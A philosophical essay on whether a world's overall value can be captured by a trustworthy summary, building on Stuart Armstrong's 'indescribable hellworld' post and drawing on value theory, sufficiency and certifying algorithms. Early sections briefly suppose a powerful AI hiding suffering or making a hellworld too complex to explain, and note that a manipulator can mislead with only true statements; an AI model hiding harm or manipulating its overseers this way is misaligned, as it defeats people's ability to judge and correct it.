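# Judging a World by a Summary: What a Trustworthy Account of Its Value Would Require

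## What it means to judge a world by a summary

A judgement about a whole world covers everyone who ever lives in it and its entire history. Philosophers make such judgements when they rank possible futures, and so does anyone who argues that one long-run future would be better than another. Nobody can inspect a world, so the judgement has to rest on a summary, an account much shorter than the world itself, produced by some person, institution or machine. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (January 2019) whether a world could be terrible in a way that nobody could describe to us, or even summarise.

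A hellworld, in Armstrong's usage, is a world of very low value by our own standards, such as one that contains a large number of simulated minds under torture. It might look fine to anyone who didn't examine it closely, or even irresistible. Armstrong used something like a counting argument to conclude that a hellworld's badness could also be beyond description. People can take in only finitely many descriptions, and far fewer if the descriptions must leave their values roughly unchanged. When a reader asked for evidence of that second restriction, the reply in the comments was to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without one's values changing. There is no reason to expect every world beyond the reach of such descriptions to be good, and a powerful AI trying to build a hellworld could make the hellish parts too complex to explain.

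The argument has a gap, because a world can be far too complicated to describe even when what is wrong with it is easy to state.

Judging a world also depends on whose standards count. Another commenter distinguished worlds whose inhabitants suffer from worlds like the one in *Brave New World*, where the inhabitants are content but an outsider is appalled. The commenter thought the first kind would be fairly easy to detect, because one can look for suffering without settling on a theory of value. Someone replied that finding suffering is hard, perhaps impossible, if a superintelligent builder has deliberately hidden it. So a summary may have to uncover hidden facts even when everyone agrees on the values.

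### The world W and the informant A

Armstrong then imagines a world, W, and a powerful AI, A, that gives us information about it. A is on our side in whatever sense we need, whether aligned, so that its goals match ours, or corrigible, so that it accepts correction. It is also trustworthy, which for Armstrong means that it always speaks to us in a way that increases our understanding. Armstrong asks whether, if W is an indescribable hellworld, A can summarise that fact for us.

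The definition of trustworthiness is based on understanding rather than truth, for a reason Armstrong gives in a companion post, *How much can value learning be disentangled*. A well-meaning expert explaining something to a layman simplifies, drops details and stresses whatever will help the layman follow, but so does a clever manipulator. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because a speaker can manipulate people with only true statements, and even with the whole truth, by choosing the order in which to present it. The only difference Armstrong could find was whether the listener ends up with a better grasp of the situation. The stipulation about A is therefore strong, because it covers what happens in the listener's head as well as what A says, and Armstrong concedes that measuring understanding is very subtle.

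Nobody knows how to build A. Armstrong was openly sceptical about getting trustworthy AIs at all, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect during training. But A is still useful as a thought experiment, because assuming an honest and competent AI lets us ask whether anything else could keep us from learning that a world is bad.

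In one sense, obviously not, because A can just tell us "it's an indescribable hellworld", which is true and short. Armstrong calls this the trivial answer and argues that A could do better by indicating, at least roughly, which of our values W violates. But the trivial answer settles whether W is a hellworld only because it comes from A. It would settle nothing if a stranger said it, and the word "indescribable" would even excuse the stranger from giving reasons.

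### A valuation to trust or a proof to check

A reader replying to *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* asked for more formal definitions of "describable" and "summarisable", and in doing so drew a distinction that Armstrong's set-up tends to obscure.

The commenter began by doubting that a world can be fully described, since any world is its own best model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) used this phrase in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* to argue that a robot does better to keep sensing its surroundings than to work from an internal description of them, because the world is always up to date and always contains every detail. The commenter added that a full description of a world can't fit inside a part of that world, though it might fit inside another one. This is probably too strong, since a very regular world might have a very short description, and the commenter did allow that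 descriptions may compress incredibly well. But for any world with much variety, the doubt seems right.

Summaries are less demanding, and the commenter considered two things a summary could be. If it is just a trustworthy valuation of the world, then summaries are possible, and the problem becomes "is there any such thing as a trustworthy summarizer". A summary could also be a selected part of a description. The commenter left open whether a suitable selection always exists, and suggested mathematical proof as the model for one. The axioms of a formal system already imply all its theorems, but someone who has only the axioms may not know whether a given theorem follows. A proof lays out steps from the axioms to the theorem that a reader can check. On this model, the summarizer's job is to find the part of the information about a world that shows the verdict to be true. The summarizer's character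 doesn't matter, because a proof is valid if its steps hold, whoever wrote it.

Asking for a valuation of a world W is very different from asking for a proof of that valuation. The only difficulty with a valuation is whether the reader can rely on the summariser or, more than that, trust it. A proof also depends on what W contains, and perhaps no small part of W shows that W is terrible. Armstrong's A provides a valuation by stipulation, which makes it easy to overlook that a proof might not be available.

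### A million towns

Suppose, for example, that a world has 1,000,000 towns. Of these, 999,900 are pleasant enough and worth +1 each. The other 100 are so miserable that each is worth −20,000, and they are hidden, meaning that nothing in the general look of the world points to them. If the value of the world is the sum of the values of its towns, the total is −1,000,100, and the world is bad.

The supposition about sums depends on another, that a value function V assigns each world W its overall goodness, V(W). Both are large assumptions, and philosophers dispute them. We will grant both for now, because the terms are easier to define when a world's value is a number.

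A summary is *accurate* if every statement in it is true. "This world contains 999,900 pleasant towns" is accurate, but it leaves out everything that makes the world bad, so a reader must want more than accuracy.

A summary is *sufficient* if any two worlds with the same summary are equally good. If S(W) is the summary of a world W and V(W) is its value, this means that V(W₁) = V(W₂) whenever S(W₁) = S(W₂). The term comes from statistics. *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* quotes a 1922 passage in which Ronald Fisher wanted a statistic that would "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". The same note gives an example from Georg Rasch's model of testing, where a person's raw score is sufficient for estimating their ability. Once the score is known, which questions they got right gives no further information about their ability.

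The word "relevant" matters in Fisher's phrase because a summary that is sufficient for one question may be useless for another. Brooks illustrates this with a stock problem from early AI, in which a monkey has to reach some bananas. A description that mentions only boxes, bananas and what is above what is enough for that task, but not for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. In the world of towns, the number of towns at each value is sufficient for V. The towns' names add nothing for that purpose, but a rescue party would need them.

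Sufficiency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If an informant always reports a world's value with the sign reversed, every report is false unless the value is zero. The reports are still sufficient, because worlds that get the same report have the same value, and anyone who knew about the reversal could recover it.

A *faithful* summary is accurate and sufficient, within a stated margin of error. The margin allows for rounding. If it is 1,000, two worlds with the same summary may differ in value by up to 1,000. Armstrong's trivial summary shows why the margin has to be stated. "It's an indescribable hellworld" places the value of W below some line without specifying how far below. A reader can use that to choose between W and a decent alternative, but not between two hellworlds.

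In research on automatic summarisation, "faithful" has a narrower meaning than it does here, close to "accurate" as defined above. The instructions for judging summaries in *Averaging Bias* (2026) count a sentence as faithful only if the source document supports every factual claim in it. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) state that a sentence can leave out some or all of the source's details and still be factually consistent. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scores coverage separately, as "informativeness", and gives the top mark only if no omission would change the reader's understanding. So people who grade summaries of ordinary documents have also found that they need two measures. Neither measure is quite the same as sufficiency, because a document summary has no single quantity like V to preserve.

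### The bare verdict and the certificate

The shortest summary that fixes the value of the world of towns is "The value of this world is −1,000,100." This is a *bare verdict*, which states how good or bad the world is without giving reasons. It is accurate, and it is trivially sufficient because any two worlds it is true of have the same value. It is therefore perfectly faithful, with a margin of zero.

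A summary that states only the world's value is impossible to check. If the value is negative, deleting the minus sign makes the summary badly false, but a reader given both versions could not tell from the text which was true. Any sufficient summary determines the world's value, so one can always keep the value, discard the rest, and still have a sufficient summary. That discards anything that might have let a reader confirm the value. Someone who asks only for faithfulness and prefers brevity will therefore end up with a value they cannot check.

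Computer scientists have met the same difficulty with ordinary programs. A user gives a program an input x, gets back an output y, and usually cannot tell whether a bug has corrupted it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the user as "at the mercy of the program". It proposes that the program return a *certificate* w along with the answer, which is extra evidence that makes the answer easy to verify. A simple checker takes x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is right for x.

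Their first example is the problem of deciding whether the points in a network can each be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. A conventional program outputs only yes or no, and McConnell and colleagues doubt that this single bit really tells the user anything about the network. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also gives the colouring, which the user can check line by line. If the answer is no, it gives a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours have to alternate around any loop, and on an odd loop the alternation fails when it gets back to the start, as anyone can see by trying to colour the corners of a triangle. By a theorem, every uncolourable network contains such a loop, but the user doesn't need to know the theorem to see that this particular loop rules out a colouring. McConnell and colleagues insist that an easy check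 is not enough unless the user also understands why passing it proves the answer.

The PrimePages entry on the *certificate of primality* distinguishes mathematical certificates from everyday ones. A diploma or wedding certificate names its issuer and carries signatures that can be checked, so its force depends on who issued it. A mathematical certificate summarises a proof and has to contain enough to reproduce it. For example, the factor 83 certifies that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can confirm the claim with one division, whoever made it. According to the entry, trial division produces no such certificate when a number is prime, so a doubter would have to repeat the entire search. Other methods do produce certificates for primes. Whether a true claim comes with a certificate can therefore depend on how someone established it.

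This kind of checking is harder to apply to worlds because the checker needs x. Someone who doubts the claim about 8,051 has the number, and someone who doubts a colouring has the network, but someone reading a summary of W doesn't have W. If the summary lists the locations of the 100 hidden towns, the list is the right kind of evidence only for a reader who can go to some of those places or has another way to find out what is there.

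### What a reader needs

A reader can safely judge a world by a summary only if the summary is enough to determine the world's value, and the reader can use it and has reason to believe it.

The first requirement is sufficiency, which presupposes that worlds have an overall value to determine. If they have none, not even A can provide one.

The second is easy to miss because the bare verdict looks so usable. But a total of −1,000,100 tells readers little if they have no idea what life is like in a town worth −20,000. A full history of every town would, in principle, let a patient reader work out how bad things are, but it would be too long for anyone to finish, and a reader's values might change before they reached the end.

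Armstrong stipulates that A is trustworthy, which gives readers grounds for believing A. A reader who gets the sentence about −1,000,100 from an actual informant has to look for grounds, either in what they know about the informant or in something that comes with the sentence.

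## Whether a world has an overall goodness to report

The world of a million towns is worth −1,000,100 only if worlds have an overall value. Several philosophers of the last century thought that worlds have no such value, rather than one that is hard to discover. If they were right, even a perfectly honest and able informant would have no overall value to report.

### Good as a what?

In *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach distinguishes two kinds of adjective. "Red" is predicative, because "this is a red car" can be split into "this is red" and "this is a car". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a sharper-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car, they can combine what they know and conclude that it is a red car. "Big" is attributive, because nobody can say whether a thing is big before knowing what sort of thing it is. A big flea, for example, is not a big animal.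 Geach argues that "good" is always attributive, so two friends could not find out that something is a good car by combining one's knowledge that it is good with the other's knowledge that it is a car.

The noun that "good" describes usually supplies the standard. Someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't know what would make one good. But some nouns, such as Geach's example "event", supply no standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, but Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. "World" seems to have the same problem, because a world isn't for anything and doesn't belong to a familiar kind whose better members we know how to identify.

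Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, reached the same conclusion by looking at what people mean when they call something good. They mean, for example, that it is a good fountain pen, good for Alfred, good at chess, or good-tasting. Thomson argues that these are not just different grounds for having a single property, goodness. St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. If both had the same property, it should make sense to ask which has more of it, but nobody can make sense of asking whether St Francis was better than chocolate. She concludes that all goodness is goodness in a way.

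Thomson also distinguishes two kinds of doubt about morality. A shallow sceptic thinks we could judge an act if we knew everything that would follow from it. A deep sceptic thinks that even then we couldn't settle which of the events were good. People rely on summaries of worlds because a world is too large to inspect, which is a shallow difficulty. Thomson's argument concerns the deep one, which she explains by denying that there is a question of which events are just plain good. If she is right, even reading a world's whole history wouldn't help us judge its overall goodness.

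Philippa Foot criticized the phrase "a good state of affairs". She told the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that she "couldn't get my feet on the ground" with such concepts, whereas virtues and vices made sense to her. But she didn't dismiss the phrase altogether. Samuel Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, quotes at length from both versions of her paper on it. A benevolent person who can ride out to rescue either a few people or many has a reason to rescue the many, and may well call that the better outcome. Justice, though, limits what benevolence may pursue. If someone could prevent several killings by committing one, Foot thought it made no sense to ask whether the killing and its results together form a better state of affairs than the alternative. In the 1983 version, she explicitly claimed that the expression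 has no meaning in such a case. She dropped that claim in 1985 but kept the general position.

Foot was writing about choices, but her restriction would severely limit anyone judging worlds. A world includes its whole history, and any history much like ours contains unjust acts that prevented worse ones. The restriction applies to onlookers too. Foot wrote in 1983 that the benevolent person doesn't wish for such a killing "either by his own agency or that of anyone else".

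### Which replies work

Scheffler doubts that we stop understanding "a better state of affairs" once injustice is involved, because many moral dilemmas consist in the thought that violating someone's rights would, this time, produce better results overall. He also points out that Foot set out to free people from the appeal of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. If the view's central question were meaningless, it would be hard to explain why anyone found it appealing. These points defeat the claim that comparing such outcomes is meaningless, though Foot could still say that a just person won't act on the comparison.

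*Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein 2014) sets out the two main replies to the argument from grammar before offering a new argument. One reply is that the same word can apply both relative to a kind and without qualification. Someone can be a famous philatelist without being famous, but Muhammad Ali was just plain famous, and perhaps pleasure is just plain good. The other reply is that if English has no word for plain goodness, philosophers can coin one, much as Einstein had to introduce new concepts for physics.

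Almotahari and Hosein think their own argument survives both. If plain goodness exists, we can think of it, and if we can think of it, we can express it by saying "pleasure is good". If "good" can express it there, it can also do so in phrases of the form "a good K". They maintain that it never does, and conclude that plain goodness doesn't exist and a newly coined word would have nothing to name. They find it incredible that ordinary language could lack a way to express a property that is supposed to guide everyday decisions. Ordinary language did lack a way to express the Higgs boson, but people don't encounter that in daily life.

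Almotahari and Hosein's argument is weakest in its treatment of the phrase "a good possible world". They argue that it can't mean "good as a possible world", just as "a famous thing" can't mean "famous in a distinctively thing-like way". In that case, anyone who understands the phrase is already using "good" in front of a noun to express plain goodness, and their argument works only if that is impossible. They can answer that the phrase only seems to make sense, like "More people have read books by Marquez than I have", but their argument was supposed to settle whether talk of a good world makes sense.

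A more useful reply is to drop plain goodness and keep only comparisons. John Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that anything one can say with "good" one can also say with "better than". "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wider than a typical river. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. Comparisons don't capture everything about width, because to say that an electron has no width is to say more than that nothing is narrower. Broome thinks goodness has no such absolute zero, so someone who knew which of any two alternatives was better would know everything about goodness. On this view, a summariser only has to say how a world compares with other worlds.

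The minus sign in −1,000,100 must then stand for a comparison, perhaps with a world without towns, though other baselines are possible. Broome imagines a person who is unconscious throughout life and so feels no pleasure or pain. It might seem natural to count such a life as zero, yet one might also think it would have been better if the person had never lived. So a summariser who calls a world bad needs to say what it is worse than.

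Almotahari and Hosein resist the move to rankings. They assume that one world can be a better possible world than another only if there is such a thing as being a good possible world. Broome can accept this, because he thinks being good is just being better than some standard of comparison. But they add that one could restate their whole case with "better" in place of "good", and this point is harder to answer. The question about St Francis and chocolate was already a comparison, so if "good" needs a way of being good, "better" does too.

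The ranking reply therefore works only if it specifies a standard, and standards are easy to supply. Almotahari and Hosein themselves allow that someone could aim at the greatest total pleasure without any notion of goodness, and "this world contains more pleasure than that one" is a clear comparison. A hellworld has very low value by our standards, and being good by our standards is a way of being good. Miles Tucker defends a stronger view in *Simply Good*. He grants Thomson that the generic goodness she attacks is incoherent, but denies that it is the kind central to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica*. A summariser doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it is enough to report where a world stands by a standard the reader knows.

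### Worlds that won't go on one scale

A standard that takes in everything people care about may still not rank all worlds from best to worst. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative. If they were exactly equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, and that doesn't seem right, so they aren't equal. To show that they are still comparable, Chang starts with a hopeless painter, who is certainly less creative than Mozart, and imagines improving him by tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She thinks no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. She calls the relation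 between them parity.

Suppose a peaceful world and a more turbulent one with greater art are on a par. Adding one pleasant town to the peaceful world improves it without making it better than the turbulent one. No assignment of numbers can represent this, because equal numbers would put the peaceful world ahead once the town is added, and unequal numbers would put one world ahead from the start.

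Critics reply that such cases show only that "better" is vague, or that we don't know enough. The disagreement matters most for worlds with different numbers of people. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) cites one philosopher who finds only some vagueness in these comparisons and another who argues that populations of different sizes are thoroughly incomparable. A number with a margin of error may be good enough if the comparisons are only vague, but if the worlds are on a par, the margin would suggest a precise value that doesn't exist.

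In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin goes further and doubts that "better than" is transitive. If it is transitive, then whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. A very long life that includes two years of excruciating torture seems better than one with slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long. That second life seems better than a third in which the pain is slightly milder again and lasts much longer. After enough steps, the pain is only an extra mosquito bite each month for an immense stretch of time. Transitivity would make the life with two years of torture better than this last life, but hardly anybody believes that it is.

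Temkin explains this by arguing that different considerations count in different comparisons. The length of the pain matters a great deal when we compare neighbours in the series, but hardly at all when we compare the two ends. If so, a world doesn't have one value that stays the same across comparisons, and no number could represent its value. A summary could still record the facts that each comparison needs.

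Broome holds that betterness is transitive as a matter of logic, because the comparative of any property is transitive. For example, if A is wetter than B and B is wetter than C, then A is wetter than C. This is convincing if a single property runs through the whole series, which Temkin denies. But most people would sooner give up one of the judgements than transitivity. Someone who keeps transitivity and won't call the mosquito bites worse than the torture has to reject one of the steps. They must then accept that some pain in the series is so bad that no length of the slightly milder pain after it would be worse.

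### A ranking that no number can carry

In the strictest version of such a priority, one quantity always comes first and a second only breaks ties. Economists call this a lexical ranking, because dictionaries order words by the first letter and then by the next. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that when both quantities vary continuously, no function that assigns each option a real number can represent such a ranking.

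Suppose each world is described by a pair (x, y), where x measures freedom from torture, y measures everything else, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a higher x always makes a world better, and that y matters only when the x's are equal. Then no function V can give better worlds higher numbers. If V existed, V(x, 1) would be greater than V(x, 0) for every x, leaving a gap between them on the number line. For any higher value x′, the world (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the gap for x′ would lie entirely above the gap for x. The gaps therefore wouldn't overlap, and since each contains at least one fraction, every x could be labeled with a different fraction. That is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

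The ranking itself is sound, since it is transitive and puts every pair of worlds in order. A two-part summary that gives x and y, together with the rule for reading them, represents it completely. Both parts can also be packed into one number by alternating their decimal digits, so that (0.12, 0.95) becomes 0.1925. This number is sufficient, because a reader can recover x and y from it, but its size does not reliably show how good the world is. For example, (0.13, 0.05) is a better world than (0.12, 0.95), but it becomes 0.1035, which is smaller.

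The result depends on x varying continuously. If x can take only whole-number values, x + y/2 represents the ranking. Rounding is a more serious worry, because any written summary has to stop after some number of digits, and even a tiny error in x can reverse the ranking. The world (0.5001, 0) is better than (0.5000, 1), but if a summariser rounds x to three decimal places, the two worlds tie on x and the worse one ranks higher because its y is larger.

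Worlds with infinitely many people cause a different problem. We might want a ranking that covers every pair of worlds, treats people equally, so that swapping two people's fortunes makes no difference, and counts a world as better if someone gains and nobody loses. Mathematicians can prove that such rankings exist, but the proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without saying how to construct them. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that no explicit formula can be proved from the standard axioms of set theory to define such a ranking. A summariser who insists on one therefore can't tell the reader what the rule is. Explicit rules do exist if some pairs can go unranked. For example, if we number the people, a rule might not compare a world in which only the even-numbered people are happy with one in which only the odd-numbered people are.

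### A table of verdicts

Armstrong suggests a fallback at the end of *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* If no single way of making our values precise is the right one, an AI could list the plausible ways and say for each whether the world is a hellworld. The same idea works for comparisons, such as between the world of a million towns and a smaller world of 1,000 towns, each worth −2.

| Standard | Million towns | Thousand towns | Better world |
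|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | −1,000,100 | −2,000 | Thousand towns |
| Average value | −1.0001 | −2 | Million towns |
| Value of the middle town | +1 | −2 | Million towns |
| Value of the worst town | −20,000 | −2 | Thousand towns |

Each row names its standard, so the table avoids the objection to plain goodness. It also handles parity better than a single number does, since it can leave two worlds unranked when the rows rank them differently. When every row gives the same ranking, the reader has an answer. The result depends heavily on which standards the table includes, because a long enough list will include one by which almost any world is fine. Armstrong asks only for the plausible standards, but someone has to decide which ones are plausible.

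When the rows conflict, a reader who has to choose must also ask which option is better given the uncertainty. Riedener imagines someone who is unsure whether human pain counts for more than a donkey's, and who has a single pill that can cure either a woman's mild headache or a donkey's much greater pain. One of the two acts is in fact better, but knowing what each theory implies doesn't settle which is better given this person's uncertainty.

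Riedener defends a method that extends ordinary decision theory. It multiplies an option's value on each theory by that theory's probability and adds the results. This requires probabilities for the theories, which the table doesn't supply. It also requires a way to compare a difference in value on one theory with a difference on another. Riedener reports that many philosophers doubt such comparisons mean anything, and Edward Gracely called them "essentially meaningless".

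The table shows how much can depend on them. Suppose the reader keeps only the first two rows and thinks them equally likely to be right. The smaller world is ahead by 998,100 in total value, and the larger one is ahead by 0.9999 in average value. If a unit of average counts the same as a unit of total, the smaller world wins. But a reader might reasonably think that one unit of average in a world of a million towns should count as much as a million units of total. The larger world's lead in average value is then worth 999,900 units of total, so the larger world wins. Neither standard specifies how to convert its units into the other's, so the reader has to choose a rate or leave the two worlds unranked.

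## What a summary must keep to fix a world's value

Suppose a reader's standard gives every world W a number, V(W), for its value. To determine that number, a summary S must be sufficient for V, meaning that worlds with the same summary have the same value. This condition holds exactly when some rule f turns summaries into values, so that V(W) = f(S(W)) for every world W. If such a rule exists, worlds with the same summary must have the same value, because f gives only one output for each input. Conversely, if worlds with the same summary always have the same value, f can be a look-up table that lists each summary with that value. If some worlds are incomparable, V can't give them all numbers, and the condition becomes that worlds with the same summary compare in the same way with every other world.

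The summary does not include the rule f, so the reader must already know it. The informant who reverses every sign is therefore useful only to readers who know about the reversal.

If the margin of error is ε, the values that fit a summary differ by at most ε, so a reader who guesses the midpoint of their range will be wrong by at most ε/2.

The philosopher Campbell Brown (2020) describes the same condition in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, calling a proposition "evaluatively adequate" if all the possible worlds in which it is true are equivalent in value. One of Brown's examples that fails this test is the proposition that either you win the lottery or someone kills you. You can't tell how much to hope for this without knowing which would happen. An insufficient summary leaves the reader with a milder version of the same problem, because it fits worlds that differ in value.

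### Why size is not the obstacle

A very large world can have a very short sufficient summary. Suppose a world has a million towns, each worth either +1 or −1. Recording each town's value takes a million binary digits. But if the world's value is the sum of the towns' values, there are only 1,000,001 possible totals, and twenty binary digits are enough to record the total.

So the length of the summary depends on how many different values V can take. Suppose instead that a bad town adds nothing, while the first town adds 1 if it is good, the second adds 2, the third adds 4, doubling each time. Every arrangement of good and bad towns now has a different total, so no system of exact summaries can make every summary shorter than a list covering every town. If a small error is acceptable, the summary can cover only the twenty towns that count for most, because the rest can shift the total by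 only about a millionth of its possible range.

The same method works for any V whose values lie within a limited range. If the range has length R, a summariser can divide it into about R/ε bands and report which band the world's value falls in. For a million towns worth between −20,000 and +1 each, the range is about 20 billion. A margin ε of 1,000 gives about 20 million bands, so an eight-digit number can identify any of them.

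But someone can name the right band only if they already know roughly what the world is worth. A sufficient summary of a large world therefore takes a lot of work to produce, even if it is short. In practice, the summariser would have to divide the work among reporters who each see one part of the world, then combine their reports. What the reporters need to include depends on how a world's value relates to the values of its parts.

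What a summary must keep also depends on its reader's value function. The world with 100 hidden, miserable towns is worth −1,000,100 in total, and a world with a million towns worth −1.0001 each has the same total and average. A summary giving the total and the number of towns is sufficient for a reader who ranks worlds by either measure, but not for one who ranks them by their worst town, which is worth −20,000 in the first world and −1.0001 in the second.

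A list of how many towns there are at each value would satisfy both readers, but not someone who cares about the order in which things happen. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes the view that a life whose days keep getting better is better than one whose days keep getting worse, even if the values of the days have the same sum. Someone who thought the same about history would need to know which centuries were good. Critics reply that an upward trajectory matters only because of its effects. If they are right, a reader who knows the value of every day, including those effects, doesn't need to know the order.

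### When local reports add up

Reporting is easiest when value is additive, meaning that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If the towns are t₁ to tₙ and v gives the value of a town, then

V(W) = v(t₁) + v(t₂) + … + v(tₙ).

Each reporter can send a single number without knowing anything about the other towns. Regional offices can add up their reports and pass on subtotals, in any order. Errors are also easy to track. If each of a million reports is off by at most 0.001, the total is off by at most 1,000. If the reports from the 100 hidden towns never arrive, the total is off by exactly what those towns are worth, and comes to +999,900 instead of −1,000,100.

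Reporters can still work separately under some rules other than addition. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, gives the example of adding the square roots of the parts' values, which favours spreading a fixed total over more parts. Two towns worth 9 each contribute 3 + 3 = 6, while one town worth 18 and another worth 0 contribute only about 4.2. The office that combines the reports takes the square roots, so the reporters' task doesn't change. Chappell's objection to all such rules is that the value of a good can depend on what else happens. The value of having a child may depend on whether the person has already achieved something similar. A reporter who sees only the birth can't supply the right number, and no formula applied afterwards can correct the error.

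Separate reports must also cover separate things. Brown shows that if the value of two propositions together were always the sum of their values, even when they overlap, every proposition would have zero value. Combining a proposition X with itself just gives X, so v(X) would have to equal v(X) + v(X), which is possible only if v(X) is zero.

A summariser is more likely to meet less extreme cases. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, imagines that John is pleased at Mary's pain, and gives this a value of −10. John is also pleased at Mary's pain while sitting, and while sitting and smoking a cigar. Anyone who adds up the values of all three states will count the same malice three times. Zimmerman avoids this by counting only the smallest states that have value of their own, which here means John's being pleased at Mary's pain.

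### Wrongdoing and its punishment

G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole often differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such a whole an *organic unity*. In Heathwood's example, an ugly patch of colour can make a whole painting more beautiful.

Moore's discussion of punishment in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, is more useful here because both parts of the whole are bad. Moore thought that wickedness and the pain of being punished for it might together be less bad than either would be alone. He explained this by distinguishing the value something has *as a whole*, which comes only from the combination of its parts, from its value *on the whole*, which also includes the values of the parts.

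Suppose a crime is worth −10, the pain of a prison sentence is worth −6, and the fact that the pain is a punishment for the crime adds 12. The parts sum to −16, the value as a whole is +12, and the value on the whole is −4. The combination is still bad, but less bad than either the crime or the pain alone.

In each of two worlds, a reporter in one town records a crime worth −10, and a reporter in another town records a prisoner's pain worth −6. In the first world, the prisoner committed the crime, so the pair is worth −4. In the second, the prisoner is innocent and the criminal goes free, so the pair is worth −16, and many people would say it is even worse. Both reporters can describe their own towns perfectly and still send the same numbers from both worlds. Even a list of the value of every part would not distinguish the worlds. The summary must also include whether the prisoner committed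 the crime, which is a fact about the two towns together.

This doesn't have to make the summary much longer. If all crimes and punishments follow the same pattern, three numbers are enough: the number of crimes c, the number of people in prison p, and the number of crimes m for which the right person is being punished. The value is then −10c − 6p + 12m. For 1,000 crimes and 1,000 prisoners, it is −4,000 if every prisoner is guilty as charged, −5,200 if 900 are, and −16,000 if none are.

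The more serious problem is knowing which combinations to look for. A million towns form about 500 billion pairs, and there are vastly more groups of three or more. If any group might have a value of its own, separate reporters can't be expected to notice it, and no supervisor could check every group. Additivity makes it safe to ignore these combinations, but without it the summariser needs a theory of which ones matter.

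A summariser could also use organic unities to excuse almost anything, since it is easy to assert that a world's miseries combine into something splendid. Moore allowed that an evil might be necessary to the greatest good, but he saw no reason to believe this of any actual evil. He thought that compassion for real suffering was better, as a whole, than compassion for imaginary suffering, but that the real suffering was always bad enough to make the total negative. This last claim does not follow from the idea of an organic unity, so a reader would have to share Moore's judgement to accept it.

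### Values that change with context

Moore assumed that the parts of an organic unity keep the values they would have elsewhere. In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) argues that a thing's intrinsic value, the value it has in itself, can change with its context. On Dancy's view, pleasure may not be good when it is malicious, so we needn't say that malicious pleasure contains something good that the whole outweighs.

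In *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), Brown sorts out the disagreement by defining three conditions. *Additivism* says that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. *Invariabilism* says that a part has the same value wherever it occurs. Together they imply *atomism*, on which each part adds a fixed amount to any whole it belongs to. If atomism is absurd, as Brown thinks, at least one of the other two must be false. Moore rejects additivism, while Dancy rejects invariabilism. Fletcher points out in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (2010) that Dancy also rejects additivism, because he thinks a part may contribute less to a whole than the full value it has there.

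Brown's 2020 paper contains a simple case in which atomism fails. On a view often attributed to Kant, it is better for virtuous people to be happy and for vicious people to be unhappy. Brown illustrates this with values of 6 for a virtuous and happy person, 4 for a virtuous and unhappy one, 2 for a vicious and unhappy one, and 0 for a vicious and happy one. Happiness then adds 2 to a virtuous person's value and takes 2 away from a vicious person's, so its contribution is not fixed.

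To fix a world's value, a summary must give the number of people in each of the four combinations of virtuous or vicious and happy or unhappy. Separate counts of happy people and virtuous people are not enough, because they don't show which people are happy. Suppose a town has one virtuous and one vicious resident, and only one of them is happy. If the virtuous resident is happy, the two are worth 6 + 2 = 8, but if the vicious resident is happy, they are worth 4 + 0 = 4. The separate counts are the same in both cases.

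In Fletcher's example, a person, A, enjoys believing that B admires him. The enjoyment seems better if B does admire A than if B loathes him. The table uses Fletcher's numbers for a view like Moore's and adds a column showing how the same results can be reached by letting the value of the pleasure vary.

| B's attitude to A | Value of the whole | Fixed values: pleasure, attitude, combination | Varying values: pleasure, attitude |
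|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +20 | +5, +5, +10 | +15, +5 |
| Indifference | +3 | +5, 0, −2 | +3, 0 |
| Loathing | −10 | +5, −5, −10 | −5, −5 |

On one account, the parts keep their values and the whole adds something, while on the other, the parts change their values. The two accounts always match here because we can count the value of the combination as part of the pleasure's value or as separate from it. Hurka (1998) shows in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* that, in general, the accounts can always give the same overall value for a state of affairs. He adds that one may still express a particular view more naturally.

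Which account is right doesn't affect whether a summary is sufficient, because f has to produce the same totals either way. But it does affect what a reporter has to know. On Moore's account, a reporter can value A's pleasure at +5 without knowing anything about B, and someone who knows about both has to add the value of the combination. On an account like Dancy's, the reporter can't value the pleasure without finding out what B thinks, so each part has to come with its context.

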